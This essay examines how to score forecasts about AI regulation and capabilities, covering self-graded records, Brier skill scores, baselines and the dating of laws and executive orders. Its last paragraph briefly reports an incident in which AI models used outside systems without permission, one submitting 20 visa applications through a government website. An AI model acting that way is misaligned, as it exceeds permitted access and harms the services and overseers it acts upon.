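The authors graded the rest of the scenario in words. They wrote that a passage about AI agents "seems correct" and that others were "fairly accurate" or "broadly accurate". They concluded that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, but did not count them.

Their comments cover about nine passages. The authors judge four broadly right and acknowledge that a fifth was already true when they published it. Their comments on three more are mixed or unsure. One of these predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, and the authors could not decide whether a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler" had proved it wrong. They were wrong about the last passage, which predicted that the leading company would be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, when the real lead was more like 0 to 2 months.

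A strict grader would exclude the passage that was already true and count only the four clear successes as correct, which gives 4 out of 8, or 50%. A lenient grader could count everything except the admitted error as correct, which gives 8 out of 9, or 89%. "Most" fairly describes the lenient result but not the strict one.

A reader asked in the comments how the authors could grade the forecast about the leading company without saying which company was ahead. The same reader had interpreted "frequently", in a remark that companies would update models frequently, as daily or weekly, and had graded the remark a B or B-minus.

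Self-graders also appeal to what they meant. The scenario predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat such as Slack and Teams. The authors doubted that this was especially common, but thought the spirit of the prediction was correct because people were letting agents work more independently. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) grades its author's prediction that AI would be able to write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI had found new proofs, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper. The author had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, and so decided that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit".

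These judgements may well be right, but nobody else can check what a forecaster was thinking at the time. Graders who use this standard should also mark down their own forecasts that came true literally but missed the point.

### Splitting the scenario into 53 claims

An outside tracker, whose creator is unaffiliated with the scenario AI 2027, divides it into 53 predictions. About a year after the scenario came out, the tracker listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Its creator combined the first three groups and reported a share of 51% (27 of 53). Counting only the confirmed predictions gives 26%, while keeping all three groups but excluding the untestable predictions from the total gives 61%.

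| Rule | Count | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only "confirmed" succeeds | 14 of 53 | 26% |
| Same, leaving out the untestable claims | 14 of 44 | 32% |
| "Confirmed", "ahead" and "on track" succeed | 27 of 53 | 51% |
| Same, leaving out the untestable claims | 27 of 44 | 61% |
| Only "confirmed" and "behind" enter the count | 14 of 18 | 78% |

The strict 26% is too harsh a measure of accuracy, because many of the predicted events were not due until 2027. The 51% is too generous, because a grader who marks a 2027 event as "on track" in 2026 is predicting that it will happen, and should change the grade if it doesn't. The fairest summary for now is that 14 claims had come true and most of the others were still undecided.

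The number 53 also depends on how the scorer divides predictions into claims. Suppose a scenario predicts that Congress will pass an AI law. One scorer might count this as a single claim, while another might separately count the bill's introduction, the vote in each chamber and the president's signature. If the law passes, the second scorer records four successes instead of one. Splitting a prediction can be useful. For example, the State of AI Report's prediction about Trump and the Supreme Court would have been easier to grade as one claim about the order and one about the ruling. But the scorer should split predictions before the outcomes are known and give related claims a combined weight of one.

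The tracker's creator thought that its result broadly agreed with the authors' own grading. This agreement is weak support for either result, because the tracker's 51% is a share of claims and the authors' 65% is a speed, so the two figures could be close by accident. The tracker is also not an independent check on the authors' grading, because its creator uses that grading as a reference point when assigning statuses.

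The creator also concluded that the scenario's predictions about safety, security and governance were doing better than its predictions about capabilities, and that some of the former had come true early. The main evidence was Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, which the scenario had predicted for early 2027. This is a success for the scenario, but the prediction was about what an AI system can do, not how governments respond.

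On governance, the tracker's creator said only that relations between the US Department of Defense and AI companies were also ahead of schedule, without mentioning a particular contract, order or law. The tracker has a page of evidence for each claim, which may contain a stronger case. The overall figure of 51% doesn't show how the governance claims fared, because it combines them with claims about benchmarks and computing power. The scenario's self-grading for 2025 doesn't show this either. In the graded passages, the leading company reassures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests, but the comments cover the model's dangerous abilities and not the reassurance.

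### When to trust a self-graded record

Authors can be useful graders of their own forecasts because they know them well and often nobody else is willing to do the work. The State of AI Report published 23 misses, and AI 2027 used the less flattering of two averages. Still, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* describes how debates reach an impasse when each side insists on scoring itself. A few safeguards make self-assigned scores easier to believe.

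Authors should keep a forecast's original wording and grade that wording. The State of AI Report promises never to edit a forecast after publication. Yet its notes record that the 2024 edition broadened a forecast that a large AI company would acquire a chip company, so that building one would also count. The report graded the broader version a hit, citing reports of fundraising and big cloud companies designing their own chips. Readers can discover the change only because the report disclosed it. Authors who want to correct a forecast should publish the correction as a new forecast.

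Graders should also give a reason for every grade. The State of AI Report's one-line reasons let a reader notice that the small image-recognition model fell short. A good reason also addresses the strongest evidence against the grade, which is hard to do in one line. Anyone who repeats a forecast should include its grade. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists the backlash against data centres among the report's strongest calls. It explains that the grade was only partial, but someone who copies the list could easily leave that out.

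Outside raters are the strongest safeguard, especially if they don't know who made each forecast. Two people could probably regrade all 69 of the State of AI Report's forecasts in a few days. Gardner and Tetlock imagine advocates also agreeing in advance on what evidence would settle a dispute and when they would have to say "I was wrong". They admit it would be very hard to create a referee whom committed partisans would accept as fair.

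A scorer of AI governance predictions can partly avoid that problem by having an optimist and a pessimist grade the same list separately and publishing both totals. Readers can then look up the forecasts the two graded differently.

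## Missing and unclear dates

Graders who agree on what a prediction means and how to treat near misses still have to decide when to grade it. The invented claim "Congress will license AI developers" is undated. Adding "once AI is powerful enough" makes it dated by a condition, because its deadline then depends on another event. Adding "before 2030" instead gives it an ordinary deadline, and anyone who marks that version wrong in December 2026 has graded it too early. Congress has passed no such law, but none of the three versions has failed yet.

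### Claims without a date

A scorer who wants to grade an undated claim has to supply a deadline, and the choice can decide the grade. Suppose that Congress has a 10% chance of passing a licensing law in any given year. The chance that it does so within n years is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 10% for one year, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. An author who confidently predicted the law will probably look reckless after one year and wise after twenty.

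Sometimes the surrounding text implies a period. An essay that advises people on how to spend money over the next few years makes claims about those years, even if its sentences contain no dates. If the text doesn't imply a period, the scorer can grade the claim at two, five and ten years and publish all three results.

### "Once AI is powerful enough"

Barnett expects rules to grow stricter as AI grows more capable, so his broadest prediction depends on a level of capability rather than a calendar date. He told critics that governments had written the policies of 2023 while AI still had only a tiny effect on the world, and that his claim was about how well society would respond at each level of capability. This is a sensible view, but it makes weak regulation hard to count against him, because a defender can always reply that AI is not powerful enough yet. If the defender's only test of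 "powerful enough" is whether governments have acted, the claim is true by definition.

Pessimists can protect their predictions in the same way. Someone who predicts that governments will act only after a disaster can dismiss earlier laws as not serious. If a disaster happens and governments still do nothing, she can say the disaster wasn't bad enough.

The word "once" also implies a second forecast, that the condition will be met, whereas "if" leaves that open. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will reach some level of capability by 2030, and a 60% chance that Congress will respond within two years if it does. The chance of both is 42%. She might be wrong about the technology and right about Congress, so a scorer should grade the two forecasts separately.

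A claim dated by a condition becomes scoreable when its author adds a measurable threshold, a time limit for the response and a date after which the claim lapses. An author could write, "If a federal agency attributes more than $1 billion of damage to a single AI incident before 2030, Congress will pass a law on frontier AI within two years of that finding." If no agency makes such a finding before 2030, the scorer leaves the claim out.

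### "It will still happen"

Forecasters whose deadline has passed often reply that the event is merely late. Tetlock and colleagues call this the *off-on-timing defence*.

In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. The report gives its forecasts about a year to come true, and in 2019 it graded this one a miss. It notes that chips were at the centre of export controls by 2022, but it has kept the original grade on the grounds that a forecast must be able to fail by its deadline.

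The authors are right to keep their original deadline. Someone who predicted in 2018 that nothing of the kind would happen within a year made the better forecast, and would unfairly lose credit if the deadline were extended. Extra time also makes a prediction much easier to get right. An event with a 20% chance each year has a 59% chance of happening at least once in four years.

Noticing early that chips would matter still deserves some credit. How much depends on how closely the prediction matched what followed, and this needs to be checked as carefully for predictions that came true late as for those that came true on time. Here, "chips" is a broader subject than access to companies in two countries.

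The authors are less strict when they describe their record as a whole. They write that their misses have "timing, more than direction" in common. Their two examples are the chip forecast and a 2023 forecast that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model. But some of their 23 misses were wrong about direction. For instance, they predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, and it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

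The defence is fairest when the exact date mattered little to the people relying on the forecast. Waiting until 2022 did little harm to a student who chose in 2018 to specialise in chip policy, but a trader who bet on restrictions within twelve months lost the bet. The defence is also more convincing if the forecaster named the likely cause of delay in advance, or can point to later steps towards the event.

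Even then, the forecaster should accept the miss and publish a new forecast with a new date. Suppose she gives a law an 80% chance of passing by the end of 2026, and it doesn't pass. Her penalty is 0.64. She then gives it an 80% chance of passing by the end of 2028, and it passes, so her penalty is 0.04. Her average penalty is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% both times. Being right the second time improves her average, but her early confidence still counts against her. Her rivals' forecasts should get the same extension.

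### Grading before the answer is in

The State of AI Report grades its forecasts every October, which is too early for some events. One forecast was that "NIMBYism" about data centres (opposition from people who don't want them nearby) would take the United States by storm and sway some midterm and governors' elections. The report gave this forecast an early grade in its 2026 edition, published on 8 October, but Americans didn't vote until 3 November.

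The results made half of the forecast easy to grade, and "by storm" seems fair. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres. The Data Center Watch project found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported tighter rules.

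It is harder to judge whether opposition swayed any elections. *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (Barrett, 2026) says that voters made their power bills a ballot issue, but the Associated Press reports that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters. The 32 wins are weak evidence, because the winners' opponents may have wanted tighter rules too. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley came to support a moratorium under pressure from his Republican opponent, and then won. The issue clearly changed what he promised but may not have changed the result. The forecast is correct if "sways" includes changing candidates' promises. If it means changing who won, a grader needs better evidence, such as surveys that asked people why they voted as they did.

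### A delay that came six weeks after the grade

In 2024 the State of AI Report predicted that early implementation of the EU's AI Act would end up "softer than anticipated after lawmakers worry they've overreached". *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025), dated 9 October 2025, gave this prediction a partial grade, explaining that the European Commission was phasing in obligations and relying first on a voluntary code for general-purpose models.

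On 19 November the Commission proposed a law that would delay parts of the Act. It passed and, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as toys and lifts will apply from 2 August 2028.

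Delaying the rules is a form of leniency, at least until they apply. The European Union's new law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also weakens companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Companies now only have to take measures that support that understanding.

There is evidence on the other side. The same law bans AI tools that make nude images of real people without their consent. According to ComplexDiscovery, the law also kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 and the full enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act excessive and complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only bought the EU time.

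The forecast was about *early* implementation, and during that period companies selling high-risk systems have not faced duties they expected, so "softer" looks right. The predicted motive is more doubtful. Lawmakers' official explanation was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, although they also admitted that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. That admission is weaker than a worry that they had overreached, so a partial score is still reasonable for the sentence as a whole.

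Most of this evidence appeared after the authors' one-year deadline. To use it, they should add a dated note beside the old grade so that readers can tell what they knew in October 2025.

### Too many steps for one year

The 2025 forecast about state AI laws would come true only if President Trump issued an order and the Supreme Court ruled against it. Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). The Supreme Court then had just under ten months to rule before the authors graded the forecast.

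The order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court rather than banning them outright, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Litigation was slow to start. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that a state law can be blocked only after the Commerce Department refers it to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a court agrees.

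The Justice Department joined its first such case on 24 April 2026, more than four months after the order. According to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI had sued Colorado in a federal district court, two levels below the Supreme Court. The case was also about whether Colorado's law was valid, while the forecast required a ruling against Trump's order, so even a very fast victory for xAI would not have fulfilled it.

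The year was over by October 2026, so the Supreme Court half of the forecast had failed, and only the order could justify a partial score. A forecaster who predicts a sequence of events has to leave time for each one. If she gives the order a 60% chance, and the Supreme Court a 5% chance of striking it down in the remaining months, the whole forecast has a 3% chance of coming true.

Air Street Press' launch post, *The State of AI 2025* (2025), gave a version of the prediction that was much easier to meet: "Trump bans state AI laws." This version leaves out the Supreme Court, so a lenient grader could have marked it correct after two months.

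### Scoring a long-dated claim midway

Barnett forecast a 60–90% chance that the United States will require tests for AI deception before 2035, a window of about 11.2 years from November 2023. By December 2026, about 3.1 of those years had passed and Congress had not enacted such a requirement. California's SB 53 requires only disclosure. A scorer can't call the forecast wrong yet, but can ask how surprising the delay is.

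If the chance is the same every year, a forecast of P by the end of T years implies this chance by year t:

1 − (1 − P)^(t/T)

For 60%, that gives 1 − 0.4^(3.1/11.2), or about 22%, and for 90%, about 47%. By Barnett's own numbers, the rules were more likely than not to be absent in December 2026.

The absence of the rules so far is therefore weak evidence against Barnett. The midpoint of his range, 75%, implies a 68% chance of no rules by now, while a sceptic's forecast of a 20% chance of rules before 2035 implies a 94% chance. The second figure is about 1.4 times the first, so someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts should now put about 58% on the sceptic's.

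Barnett's forecast should also have fallen, because less time is left for the event to happen. If the yearly chance hasn't changed, his range of 60–90% should now be about 48–81%. A forecaster who still says 60–90% has in effect raised the yearly chance and should explain why.

The yearly chance may not be constant, however. Barnett expects regulation to follow capability, and his range rises if transformative AI arrives before 2035. If the chance grows over time, most of the probability falls in the later years, and the absence of rules in 2026 matters even less.

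| How the yearly chance changes | Implied by December 2026, if 60% by end of 2034 | Implied by December 2026, if 90% by end of 2034 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays the same | 22% | 47% |
| Rises steadily from zero | 7% | 16% |
| Doubles every two years | 4% | 9% |

But this argument can also count against him, because if regulation depends on how capable AI is, faster progress brings the deadline closer. Suppose that AI in December 2026 is already as capable as he expected it to be at the end of 2030, and that the chance of regulation depends on capability alone. Then the scorer should treat about seven of the 11.2 years as used up. If each year's worth of expected progress carries an equal chance of regulation, the rules would have had a 44–77% chance of arriving by now, and their absence would be a more serious problem for the forecast.

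A scorer could turn these implied chances into provisional Brier scores. If the chance stays constant, the penalties for no rules by December 2026 are 0.05 and 0.22. If it doubles every two years, both are below 0.01. The scores depend heavily on an assumption Barnett never made, so they are a poor basis for ranking him against other forecasters. Forecasters can avoid this problem in long-range predictions by also giving probabilities for a few earlier dates.

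Early tallies of settled claims also favor people who predict action over people who predict inaction, whatever their skill. Suppose twenty claims that governments will do something before 2035 were made at the same time as Barnett's, each with a 50% chance of coming true. By December 2026 three or four should have come true, and none can have failed because the deadline has not passed, so the success rate among settled claims is 100%. For twenty claims that governments will *not* do something before 2035, the rate is 0%, because none can come true until the deadline. A fairer tally compares the number of events so far with the number that the forecasts implied by that date.

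### Which date counts for a law

"The EU will ban AI nudification apps by the end of September 2026" looks like a properly dated forecast. It still has two reasonable answers, because a law has several dates. The EU law that contains this ban, and that delayed the high-risk rules, went through these stages:

| Stage | What happened | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed | The Commission published its proposal for the law | 19 November 2025 |
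| Passed | Parliament and then the Council, which represents national governments, approved it | June 2026 |
| In force | It became part of EU law, three days after publication | 27 July 2026 |
| Applies | Companies must obey the ban | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforced | A regulator acts against a company that breaks the ban | No fixed date |

The forecast is true if "will ban" means passing a law or bringing it into force, but it misses its deadline by about two months if "will ban" means that companies have to stop offering the apps.

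Even passing a law can take more than one vote. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announces the final approval, which came on 29 June. A forecaster who predicted that the law would pass by a date between the two votes would need to have said which vote counted.

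A law can be in force for years before its rules apply. The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will not apply until 40 months after that date. A forecast that the EU would have "high-risk rules in force by 2025" could be legally correct even though no company yet had to follow those rules.

Predictions about enforcement should name a specific act, because a regulator can have the power to fine companies and never use it. For systems the AI Office supervises, the new EU law requires it to publish any decision that a company has broken the rules, with the company's name and the penalty. Those decisions could be used to resolve these predictions.

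In the United States, a court may also suspend a law before it takes effect. Colorado's governor signed the state's AI law in May 2024, and it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the federal government joined xAI's lawsuit against the law in April 2026. Someone who predicts that companies will have to obey a state law by a given date should also specify how to score the forecast if a judge suspends the law first.

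## The baseline moved between 2023 and 2026

A forecaster can get an excellent Brier score by predicting only what everyone already expects. Someone who gave a 1% chance to a worldwide ban on AI in 2025 received a penalty of 0.0001, but needed no insight to earn it. To measure *skill*, a scorer compares the forecaster with a baseline, a simple reference forecast such as "nothing changes":

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

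Skill is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who only matches the baseline, and negative, with no lower limit, for one who does worse.

Hypermind (2026), a play-money prediction market, applied this formula to 1,141 of its own questions, mostly about politics and economics. The market's skill was 0.456 against a baseline that gave every outcome an equal chance. Hypermind also tried a baseline that always predicted "no" on questions about whether an event would happen. This baseline did worse than a coin flip, even though the answer was no 62% of the time.

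Hypermind takes this as a sign that its questions were contested, but the baseline also did badly because it gave every event a 0% chance. A forecaster who does that gets a Brier score equal to the share of events that happen. If more than a quarter of them happen, that score is worse than the 0.25 she would get by giving every event a 50% chance, as a coin flip would. On these questions, the market's skill was 0.71 against "no always wins" and 0.56 against a coin flip. It would have been about 0.53 against a baseline that gave every event a 38% chance. "Nothing changes" is a fair baseline only if it is given a sensible probability, such as 90%.

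### One forecast, two baselines

Suppose someone forecast a 70% chance that a federal rule on frontier AI would be in force in the United States at the end of 2025. No such rule was in force. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order that January, and Congress had not replaced it. In December, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* adds a defence act with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Neither act regulates how companies develop frontier models.

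The forecast's penalty is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Its skill depends on what a reasonable person would have expected at the time. The baselines below are invented, but they follow the change in mood during 2023.

| Baseline | Baseline's penalty | Forecaster's penalty | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023: 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.49 | −48 |
| Late 2023: 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.49 | +0.23 |

A 70% forecast of regulation would have been bold in early 2023, and it would have scored badly. By the end of the year, a forecaster giving the same probability would have been slightly sceptical. The scorer therefore has to use the baseline from the date of the forecast. Barnett published his essay in November 2023, so the later baseline applies to it, but he also wrote that he had been predicting regulation for over a year. Any checkable predictions among those earlier remarks should be scored against the earlier,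 lower baseline, which would give them more credit if they came true.

A careful observer in late 2023 might have doubted the 0.8 baseline. Biden's order was the main federal rule, but a successor could revoke it, and Trump promised that December that he would. If Trump had an even chance of winning the election and a 90% chance of keeping his promise, the order had a 55% chance of surviving. With a baseline of 0.55 instead of 0.8, the forecaster's skill score falls from +0.23 to −0.62.

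This sensitivity is one reason a single event can only illustrate skill. The skill score divides the forecaster's penalty by the baseline's, which is tiny when the baseline is confident and right. An early-2023 baseline of 0.05 would have given a skill of −195, and one of 0.2 would have given about −11, although nobody in early 2023 could have said which of those baselines was right. The outcome was also partly luck, since a different election result could have reversed it. For a single forecast, a scorer should report the difference between the penalties. Here the forecaster's penalty was 0.48 higher than the early baseline's and 0.15 lower than the late baseline's.

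The scorer should average the penalties over many forecasts before dividing them. Suppose ten bills are before Congress, the baseline gives each a 10% chance, the forecaster gives each 30%, and three pass. Her Brier score is 0.21 and the baseline's is 0.25, so her skill is 0.16. If the scorer instead calculates her skill on each bill and averages the ten results, she gets −5.5, because each of the seven failed bills contributes −8, which outweighs her success on the other three.

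### What changed, and when

Official announcements explain why expectations rose in 2023 and fell in 2025.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1 November 2023 | 28 governments, including the United States and China, sign the Bletchley Declaration |
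| 8 December 2023 | EU negotiators reach a provisional deal on the AI Act |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Governments meet for a summit in Paris, where the United States and Britain decline to sign the closing statement |
| 11 February 2025 | The European Commission announces that it will withdraw a proposal to make it easier to sue over harm from AI |
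| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying parts of the AI Act |

Some people believed at the time that the measures of 2023 were only a beginning. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) saw a growing global consensus that the most advanced systems need special attention. They pointed out that building an apartment block was subject to more public oversight than building a frontier model, and called for a new federal regulator. A year later, Biden's executive order had been revoked. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a dramatic shift in which the federal government opposed state regulation of frontier AI and international meetings turned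 from safety to investment and adoption.

The states moved the other way, so a baseline for American regulation drawn only from federal policy would be incomplete. States passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, and in July the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. California enacted SB 53 in September, and New York's governor signed a law on frontier models in December. Despite the political change, CSIS sees an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

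Federal policy changed again in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. In June, Trump signed an executive order on vetting frontier models before release. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's technological edge. Developers can decline to take part, and Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause stating that the order creates no mandatory licensing.

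In September, six companies signed a White House safety accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they later agreed to hire external auditors and form internal monitoring teams by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. These pledges are also voluntary.

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hashim and colleagues describe the three serious frontier bills as they stood on 4 December. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, and it is the only one with a Republican backer. The revised FRONTIER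 Act would set no binding federal safety standards but, like the other two, would let the government block dangerous models.

Britain has also changed direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

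Forecasts that a federal frontier law will pass should be scored against a higher baseline now than in 2025, though nobody knows how much higher. Forecasts that the law's rules will apply by a given date need a lower baseline, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

### Grading one claim three times

The claim "governments will take AI risk seriously" has no date, so critics and admirers can each choose when to grade it. The table below uses three readings of "seriously".

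| Reading | November 2023 | February 2025 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American and British leaders treat frontier AI as a major danger | True: both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration | Mostly false: neither signed the Paris statement, and Vice-President Vance said that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety | Mostly true: both leaders have set up bodies to deal with AI, and Burnham wants a compact |
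| US federal rules bind frontier developers | Partly true: Biden had ordered a reporting duty that had not yet started | False | Disputed: officials call incident reporting mandatory but have named no penalty |
| EU law binds developers of general-purpose models | False: negotiators had no deal yet | False: the AI Act was in force, but these duties had not begun | True: the duties began in August 2025 |

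On the first reading, the claim is true, then false, then true again, so anyone can "prove" it or its opposite by choosing the month. Barnett posted his essay on the first day of the Bletchley summit, close to the best moment in three years to argue that the pessimists had been wrong. A pessimist writing in February 2025 to argue the opposite would have had equally good timing.

The third reading gives false, false and true. The EU's duties on model developers were six months from taking effect in February 2025, when commentators could reasonably say that governments had lost interest in AI safety. Laws take years to write and bring into force, so politicians' current views, as expressed in speeches and at summits, are a poor guide to which rules will be in force a year or two later.

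The scorer should publish all nine grades, because an average of them would mostly depend on how many readings she thought of.

### Events and lasting states

Some predictions need an event to happen only once, while others need a condition to last. "The United States will adopt a rule on frontier AI" came true when Biden's order took effect, if its reporting duty counts as a rule, and no later president could make it false. "The United States will regulate frontier AI" suggests regulation that continues.

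According to Anderljung and Korinek, the duty applied to developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than anyone had yet used. These developers had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection against theft and their safety test results. But it was not clear that officials could do anything if a company reported a dangerous model.

The order was in force for 448 days. That is 56% of the time between its signing and the end of 2025, so the answer depends on exactly what the forecaster predicted:

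- that the government would adopt a rule by the end of 2025, which is true;
- that a rule would be in force on 31 December 2025, which is false;
- that a rule would stay in force from its adoption to the end of 2025, which is false.

The difference can turn a bad score into a good one. With an early-2023 baseline of 0.1, the 70% forecast had a skill of −48 on whether a rule would be *in force at* the end of 2025. If the question had been whether the government would *adopt* a rule *by* then, the same forecast would have had a penalty of 0.09 and the baseline 0.81, for a skill of +0.89.

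Forecasters who mean a lasting state should therefore say how long it has to last. They can also give a probability for several dates. Someone who gave the order a 70% chance of being in force at the end of 2023, and the same chance for the end of 2024 and of 2025, would have received penalties of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.49, an average of 0.22. The order was likely to be in force in 2024 if it was in force in 2023, so the three forecasts are not independent, and the scorer should give them the combined weight of one forecast.

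The White House accord of 2026 raises the same problem. It will be easy to check whether a lab has hired an external auditor by 31 December, but Stan points out that nothing sets a deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A forecaster who predicted that "frontier labs will submit to outside audits" could claim success on 1 January, before any auditor has examined a model.

### The 40% forecast about Biden's order

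One reader of Barnett's essay estimated about a 40% chance that, by late 2025, safety experts from different camps would call Biden's order largely unhelpful or disappointing. The reader had in mind complaints that the order had provided cover for accelerating AI, moved safety people into impressive-looking government jobs with little influence, or failed to improve policy. Trump revoked the order before that deadline.

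The question should still be scored even though the order had been revoked by late 2025, because the reader did not make the forecast conditional on the order's survival. An order can disappoint people by being revoked before it achieves much. A scorer who cancelled the question on the grounds that nobody could judge a revoked order would therefore throw out some of the cases in which the reader was right.

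The revocation doesn't prove that the forecast came true either. The forecast was about what safety experts would think, and the revocation was the president's decision. An expert who regretted the revocation presumably thought the order was doing some good.

The scorer should instead collect what experts had said about the order by the end of 2025. She could list twenty people who had published on AI safety policy before November 2023, sort them into camps, and find everything they wrote about the order by that date. The forecast would count as true if, in each camp, more than half of those with a clear view called the order largely unhelpful or disappointing. Surveying the same people now would be less reliable, because the events of 2026 may have changed how they remember the order.

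Even this procedure doesn't settle how to interpret "unhelpful/disappointing", which the reader joined with a slash. An expert could easily find the order helpful while it lasted and its early revocation disappointing. The revocation made the forecast much easier to fulfil if either word is enough, but it matters much less if the expert has to condemn what the order did. The scorer should grade both versions. In each, a 40% forecast gets a penalty of 0.36 if it came true and 0.16 if it did not. Relative to a 50% forecast, those penalties give skill scores of −0.44 and +0.36.

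The reader could have avoided most of this by adding the sentence "If a president revokes the order, judge it by its effects up to that day." Forecasts about executive orders nearly always need such a sentence, because an order can end before the forecast is due to be scored.

### Counting laws, judging strictness and checking enforcement

"AI regulation will increase" can't be scored without a measure, even though it sounds easier to score than "governments will take AI risk seriously". A forecaster who predicted more federal regulation in 2025 was right if measured by the number of federal AI laws on Steptoe's list, which went from zero to one. The same forecast was wrong if measured by the strictness of the rules for frontier AI, because the only federal reporting duty on developers of frontier models disappeared that year.

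Counts also depend on how far a bill has to get before it is counted. Introduced bills, bills that clear a committee and enacted laws can all be called "activity", but the number of introduced bills grows much faster than the number of enacted laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observes that Congress has introduced many AI bills but made limited progress towards enacting them.

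Even a change in terminology can make a count misleading. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that Trump had signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the administration now prefers "super intelligence". Stanford HAI counts a state law only if its text contains "artificial intelligence". If states adopted the new term and Stanford HAI kept its rule, the count could fall even if lawmakers passed as many laws as before.

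To measure strictness, a scorer could give 0 to no rule, 1 to a voluntary pledge, 2 to a duty to disclose information, 3 to a duty to meet a government safety standard, and 4 to a duty to get approval before release. Biden's order would score 2, as does California's SB 53. Federal policy fell to 1 rather than 0 in early 2025 because companies had not withdrawn their 2023 pledges. It was still at about 1 after the June 2026 order, and the MONITOR Act would raise it to 4. Averaging these scores across countries would be misleading because they only rank the rules, and moving from 1 to 2 may not matter as much as moving from 3 to 4.

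A single law can also make regulation stricter at one level of government and weaker at another. The draft Great American AI Act would create federal rules for frontier models, but FPF reports that it would also, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Bullock calls it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good. If Congress had passed it in July 2026, the count of federal laws would have risen by one, but graders could have disagreed about whether regulation had become stricter.

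The text of a rule also doesn't always show how much it constrains companies. The law firm Taft suggests in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that taking part in the voluntary vetting may become an industry norm. Hashim and colleagues go further, describing the MONITOR Act's licensing as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. If they are right, a score of 1 understates the pressure on developers.

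Other rules may constrain companies less than their wording suggests. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had used outside systems without permission. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that one model submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. The White House then told AI companies they had an obligation to report and fix such incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) broke the story. The official statement mentioned no penalty or means of enforcement, so the measure could work like a 1 on the scale even though it looks like a 2.

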